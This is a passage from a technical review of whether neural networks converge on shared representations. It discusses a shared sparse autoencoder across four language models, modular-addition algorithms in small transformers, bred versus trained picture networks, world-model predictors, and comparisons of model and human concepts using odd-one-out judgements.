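| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | – |

Using one model to select the features, SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as four dedicated SAEs. SPARC and the crosscoder score badly largely because they fail on Gemma, which has unusual activation sizes.

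The 0.749 for rebuilding another model is slightly inflated, because the features were chosen by a vote across all four models, including the target, and the rescaling used the target's true size. In a stricter test, the features were chosen using one model alone and the scale was fixed in advance. Ognev and colleagues put the resulting reconstruction into the target model and measured how well it still predicted text, where 1 is its normal performance and 0 is its performance with its activations replaced by their average. The score averaged 0.94, compared with 0.95–0.97 for a reconstruction from the target's own features. However, the target's predictions changed more than they did with its own features, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.45–0.65 instead of about 0.3.

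Individual features also correspond across models. With SharedSAE, when each model chose its own features, the activations of a typical feature in two models had a correlation of 0.785. In the same test, the correlation was 0.428 for dedicated SAEs matched after training. Two SAEs of the same model had a correlation of 0.77, about the same as SharedSAE's. For a given token, the four models chose 59 of their 128 features in common, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

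This supports the idea that separately trained SAEs of different models disagree partly because each learns one of many good dictionaries. At least one dictionary suits all four models with little loss of accuracy. But Ognev and colleagues trained the models' encoders to agree, so it is unclear how much of the agreement the training created.

### Which agreement the training rewards

Two of the measurements follow almost directly from the loss. The loss includes cross-reconstruction, and it effectively includes the correlation between models too, because a decoder can use another model's features only if their strengths rise and fall with those of its own model's features. Selecting features separately for each model makes the test harder but not independent of the loss, since half of the training steps trained the encoders to select features that were useful for the other models.

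In an experiment with a smaller dataset, removing the cross-reconstruction term reduced the variance explained in another model's activations from 0.602 to 0.042, and the correlation from 0.874 to 0.698. How well each model was reconstructed from its own features hardly changed, going from 94.5% to 94.3% of the dedicated level. A dictionary can therefore be made translatable with little effect on how well it reconstructs each model, but it has to be trained for this. Even the remaining correlation of 0.698 isn't independent of the training, because the models still jointly determined a common set of features.

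For 90 features, Ognev and colleagues had a separate description written from each model's most activating texts, and in 88 cases all four described the same concept. This agreement is less independent of the loss than it looks. The loss contains no descriptions, but a feature that is active on the same texts in two models will automatically get matching descriptions, and the researchers had picked these features from candidates with high correlations between models. A wider test with automatic descriptions found clear ones for only a minority of features.

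A search for more abstract concepts started from 13 families that earlier SAE studies had reported. A feature counted only if it responded to the concept in all four models and its strongest activations on new text also matched the concept. Most candidates failed. Those that passed included a feature that responds to praise in both English and French, one for the conditional mood, and one for hedging words such as "perhaps".

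The features' effects on what a model writes are better evidence, because neither the loss nor the vote involves them. Ognev and colleagues added the direction of one feature to each model's activations and recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. For a typical feature, two models shared 19% of these tokens, compared with zero for mismatched features. This measure understates the agreement because it compares the tokens' spellings rather than their meanings. For example, a feature for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with a similar meaning in Qwen3.

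They then steered the models with 12 of the features. At a feature's natural strength, the share of texts that expressed its concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points in every model, while random features changed it by at most 4. Doubling the strength produced a larger effect but less coherent text. Features for broad topics, such as geology or religion, worked in most models. Features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, worked in none. The models are therefore also similar in which features fail to steer them, though 12 features are too few to support a strong conclusion.

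Across a larger set of features, scores for how well a feature affects a model's output correlated at about 0.48 between models. This is some evidence that SharedSAE also passes the fifth test of sharing, equal effects, but it is much weaker than the evidence for the fourth.

Ognev and colleagues also fitted an ordinary linear map, without any dictionary, between each pair of models. These maps explained 61% of the variance in the target's activations. An early version of SharedSAE explained 73% on the same test, but it also used the target's vote and size. A linear map can therefore translate most of what SharedSAE can, and the agreement loss cannot have created that part.

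### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

The agreement could still be specific to the four models used to train the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues therefore trained SharedSAE on three of them, froze the dictionary and the three models' encoders and decoders, then trained only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. They repeated this with each of the four models as the added one. On average, the added model's reconstruction explained 97.9% as much variance as its dedicated SAE, and its features correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if it had been included from the start.

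Three models were also added to the full dictionary. Qwen3.5 2B, which replaces most of its ordinary attention with a variant that needs less compute, reached 97% of the performance of its dedicated SAE. Hunyuan 1.8B, from a developer that had no model in the original group, and an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B both did as well as their dedicated SAEs. Existing feature descriptions can then be reused for a new model, which would save a lot of work if they remain accurate.

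A new encoder can learn to copy the existing models' feature selections, so this is not entirely independent evidence either. A more revealing variant omits the new encoder and trains only a decoder to rebuild the new model's activations from the features that the other models computed for the same text. This explained 79.5% as much variance as a dedicated SAE for Gemma, and 88.1% as much for Qwen3.5. Neither model had influenced the dictionary or which features were selected, so the loss for agreement cannot explain these results.

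Some of the 79.5% may not reflect shared knowledge. Even an untrained network's activations depend on its input words, so a dictionary that records those words would predict some of the activations. Repeating the test with an untrained network as the new model would show how much of the 79.5% comes simply from giving the networks the same text.

Ognev and colleagues report that three SharedSAE runs with different seeds explained almost exactly the same amount of variance. This doesn't show that the runs learned the same features, because Ghosh and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs can learn different features and still reconstruct equally well. Matching the features of two runs would be more informative. If they differ as much as those of ordinary SAEs do, a concept that four models share in one dictionary might be split between several features in another.

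### Features found in only one model

A feature that only one model uses could be a concept that the others lack. Ognev and colleagues looked for such features in SharedSAE. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features seemed to belong to a single model, but only 305 of these still did in a sample of 100,000. Most of the rest turned out to be used by several models or too rare to classify.

The larger sample also contained some new candidates. From all the candidates, Ognev and colleagues picked the 66 that had little or no measurable correlation with other models, and examined the encoders' responses as they were before feature selection. In 41 cases, the other models responded to the same texts, but the feature ranked too low to be selected. One case was unclear, which left 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary.

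The count of 24 single-model features can't be used to estimate how many concepts are unique to a model. The dictionary has limited space and training favors features that are useful to all four models, so concepts that only one model has may be left out. Also, 21 of the 24 features are Gemma's, which suggests that some of them have more to do with its unusual activation sizes than with its concepts.

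In 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken, whose alignment program SharedSAE extends, looked for differences between models instead of similarities. They used a crosscoder to compare models from different families, and reserved part of its dictionary for features unique to each model. The features they found included ones for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B, American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, and refusal to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

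These are mostly attitudes and habits, which developers can instil through their choice of data and later training. The other models presumably have a concept of the Chinese Communist Party or of copyright, but they lack the tendency to respond to it in this way. The four models that shaped SharedSAE had not had such later training, and their data was mainly educational web pages in English, so these differences would have been hard to find in them.

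Claims that a feature exists in only one model need particular care, because the tools can produce them by mistake. In 2025, Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty in an ordinary crosscoder can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it. A dictionary with space reserved for differences between models has the opposite weakness to SharedSAE's, since training can fill that space with unimportant differences. The evidence is most convincing when the feature also changes behaviour in the model that has it, and a direct search of the other model, with a probe or a translated direction, finds no counterpart.

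## Experiments that vary the cause of convergence

Most of the models compared so far have similar architectures, similar objectives and overlapping training data. When two of them learn similar representations, the cause could be any of these or the structure of the world that the data describes. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one at a time. This is easiest with small networks, because researchers can train hundreds of them on a task with a known solution.

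### Adding on a clock face

If a meeting starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. This is addition modulo 12, in which the count starts again after 12. You can do the same sum by adding angles on a clock face. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on this kind of addition uses much the same method. It learns a vector for each number, and these vectors lie on circles. With n numbers, the position of a is

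(cos(2πka/n), sin(2πka/n)),

where k is a whole number called the frequency. An ordinary clock has n = 12 and k = 1. With k = 5, each hour is 150° further round than the last, so the same hours appear in a different order.

The network adds the angles of a and b by multiplying coordinates, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), which is highest when c is correct. A single frequency k rarely separates the correct answer clearly from nearby numbers. With 59 numbers and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.994. Adding the scores for k = 3, 17 and 44 gives the correct answer 3 and the next number 0.69.

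### Changing only the random seed

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended this to other groups. A group is a set of operations that can be chained together and undone, such as the turns of a clock hand or the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two operations, a and b, and has to output the single operation ab that is equivalent to applying both.

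According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks do this by representing each operation a as a matrix M(a), chosen so that M(a)M(b) = M(ab). For the clock, M(a) is a rotation by the angle of a. The networks multiply M(a) by M(b) to get M(ab), then score each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of M(ab)M(c)⁻¹. This sum is largest when c is correct, because M(ab)M(c)⁻¹ is then the identity matrix. For the clock, the sum equals twice the cosine score given above.

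Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices. For rearrangements of five objects, the simplest set has two values, 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Others use matrices of size 4×4, 5×5 or 6×6. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the simplest set and one 4×4 set explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Removing the rest of the variance reduced the loss on new problems by 70%, so it was apparently noise.

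They then trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Most learned two sets of matrices, typically the same two as before, but some learned different sets or more than two. None learned the 6×6 set. Simplicity only partly explained which sets the networks learned, since they preferred one 4×4 set to another of the same size that would have performed better for the same total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, in which networks share a general method but carry it out with different components, whereas strong universality would require the same components every time.

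### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the task fixed (adding a and b modulo 59) and changed the transformer's architecture by mixing ordinary attention with constant attention in various proportions. Ordinary attention combines information in a way that depends on the input, so the network can use it to multiply. With constant attention alone, the network can only add the vectors for a and b before passing them to its ReLU neurons.

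They found that such a network uses the midpoint between the two vectors. On a 12-hour clock with a radius of 1, the midpoints look like this:

| Hours | Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | 1 | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 3 and 9 | 12 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

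Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, because 2 × 15° = 30° and 2 × 195° = 390°, both of which point to 1 o'clock. The network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, since each answer has its own pair of slices inside the circle. Its score is

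|cos(πk(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

which is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

The method fails for numbers opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum. Using several circles solves this, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three. In one network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula explained 75%.

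Another test measures how similarly the output responds to a small change in either input vector. A score of 1 means the responses are identical, and a pizza network scored 0.99 while a clock network scored 0.33. By such tests, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention increased, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. A small change in architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm from the same data and objective.

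Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza solutions are two implementations of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which concerns reconstructing a number from its remainders.

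In the earlier clock example, 10 + 3, dividing 10 and 3 by 3 gives remainders of 1 and 0. The answer must therefore have remainder 1, so it is 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing by 4 gives remainders of 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Since 5 has remainder 1 when divided by 4, the answer must also be 1, 5 or 9. Only 1 is on both lists. Each list is called a coset.

This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. But a neuron with frequency 17 has nearly the same activation for 0, 7 and 14, because adding 7 moves a number round the circle by 17 × 7 = 119 places, which is two full turns and one extra place. These numbers are therefore neighbours on the circle, and McCracken and colleagues call a group of such neighbours an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one approximate coset, and a handful of frequencies is enough to identify the correct number.

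McCracken and colleagues found neurons that fit this account in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that produce them. This is good evidence that the networks use cosets where they can. Stander and colleagues also found cosets in 2024, in networks trained on permutations, and McCracken and colleagues argue that this refutes the matrix method that Chughtai and colleagues proposed for all groups. They conjecture that networks learn approximate cosets for every group, but they did not test groups between these two cases.

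The plan is general enough to leave many details open, including the number of frequencies. A network with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for its inputs uses all 29 frequencies possible for 59 numbers. Adding a second hidden layer or learned input vectors reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues could not explain why.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a more specific claim. They group the neurons in the first hidden layer by frequency and look at the shape that all pairs (a, b) form in each group's activations before ReLU. A neuron of this kind receives

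cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′),

where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers and φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the activations depend only on the sum of the two circle vectors. All pairs then lie on a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are unrelated, the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes up four dimensions.

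Across hundreds of networks, clock networks also had the disc. In one that Zhong and colleagues had trained, two directions explained over 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as first described, does not occur in practice. But Zhong and colleagues' tests did separate the two kinds of network, so sharing a shape in one layer doesn't make them equivalent throughout.

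Networks without attention that concatenated the two input vectors, instead of adding them, learned the torus. A linear map can flatten the torus into the disc by adding matching coordinates, but no linear map can reverse this. Linear translation between the two architectures is therefore possible in only one direction, although both solve the same task with the same data.

Whether the networks have learned the same thing depends on the level at which we describe them:

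| Level of description | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes |
| General plan | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape in the first hidden layer | Clock and pizza networks do; networks that join their inputs differ |
| Frequencies or matrices | Not reliably, even if only the seed differs |

Two networks can share an algorithm and still get a low similarity score, because similarity scores operate near the bottom of this table. Suppose two networks use the same method, but one places the 59 numbers on a circle with frequency 3 and the other uses frequency 17. Across all the numbers, the coordinates on the two circles are uncorrelated, so CKA and CCA are both exactly zero, and no linear map can predict either circle from the other. This is compatible with the theorem about linear maps between networks with equal predictions, because these two networks choose the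 same answers but give different scores to the wrong ones.

### One picture, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) changed how the weights were found. They started with Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network draws each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position and distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more as parents. The site then created offspring by altering the parents' weights and sometimes adding neurons, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

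Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error. The two networks produce practically the same colour for every pixel.

The activations of a single neuron across all pixels also form a picture, which shows what that neuron contributes. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network contains a patchwork of patterns that becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network might open the mouth or close an eye, but in the trained network it distorts the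 whole face.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate mechanisms handle what should be one concept, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional training generally leads to such representations. To check whether the trained network would look just as orderly in other coordinates, they examined the main directions of variation instead of single neurons and changed the weights in random directions. The difference remained in these tests and with ReLU networks, and they also found it for two other pictures.

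Here the two networks behave the same but differ internally. This bears most directly on the fifth test of sharing, whether a change has the same effect in both networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent in everything we observe and still respond differently when we intervene.

The cause of the difference is less clear, because several things changed at once. The bred network grew in stages, and at each stage people kept pictures they found interesting. If small changes to a network produce sensible new pictures, its descendants are more likely to be interesting, so breeding may favour orderly representations. The trained network only had to match one picture. Kumar and colleagues think the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent. They expect breeding towards a fixed target to produce disorderly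 representations too, and suggest that gradient descent with a more open-ended goal might avoid them.

Kumar and colleagues have much weaker evidence about large models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three attempts. They infer that it used different mechanisms for stationery and birds. But a single adding mechanism could also fail if something about the birds interfered with its input, which would be entanglement without fracture. They acknowledge that such errors fade in larger models and argue that the fracture may persist unseen. That is possible, but then only evidence from inside the models can support the hypothesis, and some of that evidence counts against it. For instance, the shared dictionary described in the previous section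 had one feature for praise in both English and French, and that feature worked in all four models.

A network that draws a single picture also gains little from reusing mechanisms. A language model has to handle counting in millions of contexts, and a separate mechanism for each would use up a lot of its capacity. The skull shows that good output doesn't guarantee an orderly representation, but it doesn't show how common fracture is in models trained on many tasks.

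### Predicting what happens next

Most evidence on training objectives comes from existing models. In 2024, Ciernik and colleagues reported that the objective strongly affects whether vision models that represent one set of images similarly also do so for another set. Similarity was more consistent across image sets for models that learn from unlabelled images than for classifiers or models trained on captioned images. Existing models usually differ in more than their objective, so this comparison doesn't isolate the objective's effect.

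Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. Theirs has a frozen image encoder, which turns each video frame into vectors, and a six-layer transformer, called the predictor, which predicts the vectors for the next frame. They suggest that accurate prediction pushes predictors towards a shared structure whatever the encoder. To test this, they trained predictors of the same design on the same five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or manipulating a rope, and varied only the encoder.

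The experiment compared seven encoders: four sizes of DINOv2; SigLIP, which had learned from captioned images; MAE, which had learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images; and ResNet. ResNet uses the older convolutional design, and the other six are transformers. The reference was the predictor for the smallest DINOv2 after ten passes through the training data. During training, the predictors for SigLIP and MAE shared more and more nearest neighbours with the reference on most tasks. The predictors for the other DINOv2 encoders were similar to it from the start, and the one for ResNet remained dissimilar.

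The encoders already agreed to some extent before the predictors were trained, so Li and colleagues tested whether the predictors simply inherited this agreement. Agreement was usually lower in the predictors after one training pass than in the encoders, but it often rose again by the tenth. Over the same period, the predictors did not generally become more similar to their own encoders. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that training created some new agreement. When training continued for up to 50 passes, however, agreement sometimes levelled off or fell.

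The experiment doesn't show that prediction caused the rise. All the predictors had the same objective, design and training videos, so any other objective might have produced the same rise. The experiment didn't compare them to networks trained on the same videos for a different objective.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap between ResNet and the others to architecture. But ResNet's world model was also much worse at most tasks, so its low similarity could reflect a poor model of the task. It succeeded in pushing an object into place 26% of the time, compared with 68–90% for the others. The maze results are some evidence against this explanation, because ResNet succeeded in 76% of attempts there, slightly more than three of the four DINOv2 models, and was still the least similar to the reference.

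They also stitched predictors together after the third layer and measured how often the combination reached its goal:

| First half | Second half | Success in maze | Success in wall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

On their own, the models for the smallest DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded in 90% and 86% of attempts at the wall task. DINOv2 followed by SigLIP succeeded in 62%, which is 72% of SigLIP's own rate. Li and colleagues instead divide each combination's success rate by the product of the two original rates, which makes the results look better than they are. For this combination, that gives 0.62/(0.90 × 0.86) = 0.80.

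The maze results may be partly due to the stitches, which were small nonlinear networks and so more powerful than a linear map. The wall task is more informative because stitching failed for some pairs. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to MAE's weaker performance, but the complete MAE model succeeded in more than half of its attempts. Its first three layers evidently contain enough information for its own later layers, so the problem seems to be in translating that information for another model.

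### Agreement and shared training data

A common worry is that models converge only because they learned from the same data. The experiments above can't settle this, since the networks in each comparison shared a task, a picture or a set of videos. They do show that shared data is not enough to produce agreement. The 50 networks that learned to combine rearrangements had the same task and architecture but did not all learn the same matrices. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers learned from the same photographs but arranged the classes differently.

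Shared data isn't necessary for convergence either. DINOv2 learned from images alone and the language models in the comparisons learned from text, yet they agree on broad categories. But people took most of the photographs and wrote most of the text, and they tend to photograph and describe the same things. If wolves mostly appear with snow in both, models of either kind may associate the two without sharing any training examples. Their agreement would then partly reflect what people choose to record.

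Jha and colleagues translated text embeddings between models without paired examples, using separate texts for each model. This does not rule out shared training data as the cause of convergence, because the separate texts were used to train only the translator. The embedding models had already been trained, probably on overlapping data.

A direct test would be to train networks of the same architecture on two non-overlapping halves of one collection, then on two collections with different selection biases, such as holiday photographs and footage from automatic cameras in the same places. If the representations agreed in the first case but much less in the second, the biases of a collection would explain a large part of the agreement. If they agreed about equally in both, the structure of the world would be the more likely cause.

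## Concepts shared between humans and models

All the networks discussed so far learned from pictures and texts that people had made. Testing whether the networks share concepts with those people is harder than comparing networks with each other, because nobody can record every neuron in a person's brain for a million sentences. Psychologists infer concepts from behaviour, such as which objects people call alike or which birds they consider good examples of a bird. Neuroscientists also use brain scans, which measure activity only coarsely.

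### From choices to dimensions

In the odd-one-out task, people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two, which also shows which two they find most alike. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) notes that people may pair a tomato and a glass of milk as food if the third object is a table, but probably not if it is wine, because milk and wine have more in common.

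To get from choices to dimensions, researchers give every object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and treat the dot product of two lists as the similarity of the two objects. The probability that object k is the odd one out is then

P(k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)],

where xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ are the three lists. Suppose the lists look like this:

| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
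|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Among tomato, milk and table, only tomato and milk have a similarity above zero, at 2, so the table is the odd one out with probability e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or 79%. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 3, and the tomato has a similarity of 2 with each, so the tomato is the odd one out with probability 58%.

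In practice, only the choices are known, so a program starts with random lists and adjusts them to make the observed choices more probable. A penalty on the size of the entries pushes most of them to zero, as in an SAE, so a dimension remains only if it explains enough choices. The program isn't given categories such as food or furniture. People name each dimension afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest values on it.

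Rotating all the lists together would preserve every dot product, so the choices alone can't determine the axes. The ban on negative numbers and the preference for zeros mostly determine them. For the 1,854 everyday objects in a collection called THINGS, about 1.45 million choices gave 49 dimensions and 4.7 million gave 66, so the number of dimensions isn't a count of human concepts.

There is also a limit to how well any model can predict individual choices. Some triplets, such as the suit, flamingo and car in *VICE* (2022), have no obvious answer. Researchers estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, from how consistently people answer the same triplet. For THINGS, it is about 67%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

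### The same questions for people and models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put these questions to two models. There are 1.06 billion possible triplets of the 1,854 objects, so they used the 4.7 million that 12,340 people had already judged. GPT-3.5 received the name and a short description of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. They then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices, to match the number for people:

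| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own new choices predicted from the dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions with a correlation above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Dimensions needed to explain most choices about one object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

Across 1,854 objects, unrelated dimensions would typically have a correlation of about 0.02, so these matches aren't due to chance. But a correlation of 0.4 means that two dimensions share just 16% of their variance. Du and colleagues also report that people and both models share 38 of the 66 dimensions, but they use a correlation threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to only 4% of the variance.

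Dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport appeared in people, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. People also had dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical objects that had no good counterpart in the models. The models had narrower categories. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and separated livestock from wild animals. Some human dimensions split in Gemini, and others merged. For example, "animal-related" and "disgusting" both corresponded to a single dimension for insects.

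The absence of "red" from GPT-3.5's dimensions is weak evidence that it lacks the concept. GPT-3.5 read a description of the object in general and never saw the red example in the photograph. Du and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of the particular image would have made its choices more human. They make a similar point about people, who know what vegetables are but have no separate dimension for them. The method finds the properties a person or model uses to judge similarity, which are only some of those they can recognise.

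The dimensions also come from the models' answers, so they don't directly describe activations. For two open models, Du and colleagues compared the object similarities implied by the model's choices with those computed from its activations. The correlation between the two was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also processes images. Qwen2-VL's choices matched human similarities much better than its activations did (0.70 and 0.42), while for Llama 3.1 the two hardly differed (0.51 and 0.49). A model can therefore answer much as people do without having similar activations for similar objects.

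### How much depends on the question

For people, different ways of asking about similarity tend to give compatible answers. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested whether the same is true of a language model. It used three tasks: checking which features each object has, picking the odd one out, and rating pairs for similarity. The results show how much of the variation in human similarities each of the model's tasks explained:

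| Task given to the model | Human feature lists | Human odd-one-out choices | Human pair ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Odd-one-out choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

The model's feature lists suggest that its concepts agree closely with human ones, though its pair ratings alone would have suggested that they were nothing alike. The model evidently had most of the relevant information but did not use it consistently. Its pair ratings may have been poor because of something like difficulty with numerical scales, and newer models may do better. A poor match on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

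*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) computes similarities from the activations of Llama 3 70B, without asking questions. Its predictions of human odd-one-out choices still fell short of its estimated noise ceiling of 67.7%.

### Vision networks and levels of abstraction

Researchers can't ask an ordinary image network which two of three photographs are most alike, but they can treat the two with the most similar activations as its choice. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) fitted dimensions to such choices in the same way as for people, and found 70 for the network and 68 for people. Both sets included visual properties and meaningful categories, but the network's were mostly visual and people's were mostly categories. Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to interpret,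 but comparing them directly with people's revealed substantial differences, which is a good reason not to treat a sensible label as evidence of a shared concept.

The mismatch also varies by subject. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that food and animal concepts are easy to recover from image networks, while sports and royalty match poorly, especially in networks trained on the standard ImageNet photographs. A linear map fitted to human choices improved the match, including on two other sets of human judgements. So the mismatch arises partly because the networks give the wrong weight to information they already have.

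Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used such a map to train other networks. Their method, AligNet, has three steps:

1. Fit a linear map and a shift to a large vision model so that it predicts human choices on THINGS. This "teacher" reached 61.7%, with a noise ceiling of 66.7%.
2. Group ImageNet photographs into clusters, draw triplets from them, and let the teacher give each possible choice a probability.
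3. Train other vision models to reproduce these probabilities.

They also collected new human judgements of three kinds. Coarse triplets contain objects from three broadly different categories, fine triplets contain three objects from one category, and boundary triplets test whether two objects belong together and the third doesn't. The models' scores are the share of triplets on which they chose the same object as most people did:

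| Triplets | Models before training | After AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Models can exceed the agreement between people because they only have to match the majority, and individual people often don't.

Before AligNet, the worst model was barely better than chance on coarse triplets, which test how three separate categories are related, such as whether a lizard is more like a fern or a horse. One of the original networks placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures and colours. These results are compatible with the earlier finding that networks agree on broad categories. That finding concerned which items are neighbours, and two systems can draw the same boundaries around categories but arrange the categories differently. Boundary triplets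 are the closest equivalent in the human comparison, and the models did well on them.

Models trained on more than images also have this problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about the same as the better vision models or slightly higher, but clearly below the AligNet models.

After AligNet, the vision models were also much more like one another, as expected, because they all had the same teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured how long people took to answer, as a sign of how unsure they were. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5, although the training had not used response times. The models also improved in 32 of 40 tests that required them to classify images after seeing one labelled example per class. Learning human categories probably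 wouldn't help so widely if they were an arbitrary convention, although many of these tests use labels that people invented.

### Good and bad examples of a bird

People consider some members of a category more typical than others, such as a robin compared with a penguin among birds, and their ratings are quite consistent. In 2025, Shani and colleagues compared language models with human categories and typicality ratings from classic psychology experiments. When they clustered the models' word vectors, the groups matched human categories well above chance. But the similarity between an item's vector and the vector for its category name predicted typicality only weakly. A model could therefore group both robins and penguins with birds without representing the robin as more typical.

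This pattern fits what we know about separately trained networks, which agree much more on which items belong together than on the exact distances between them. To recognise a penguin as a bird, a model only needs to place it nearer to other birds than to fish or mammals, whereas typicality depends on graded distances within the category.

The typicality result could also be partly due to how typicality was measured. The vector for the word "bird" contains information about grammar, frequency and other uses of the word, so the distance from "robin" to it may be a poor measure of how typical a robin is. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* found that people's typicality ratings can be predicted from the dimensions behind their odd-one-out choices. A fairer test would derive typicality from a model's choices in the same way. If the mismatch remained, it would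 be much stronger evidence that models lack this part of the human concept.

### Predicting brain activity

Brain recordings offer a comparison that doesn't rely on people's answers. Most recent studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which follows changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. A person in the scanner hears a story, for example, and a language model processes the same text. Researchers then fit a linear map from the model's activations f(x) to the brain's response b(x):

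b(x) ≈ W f(x) + c.

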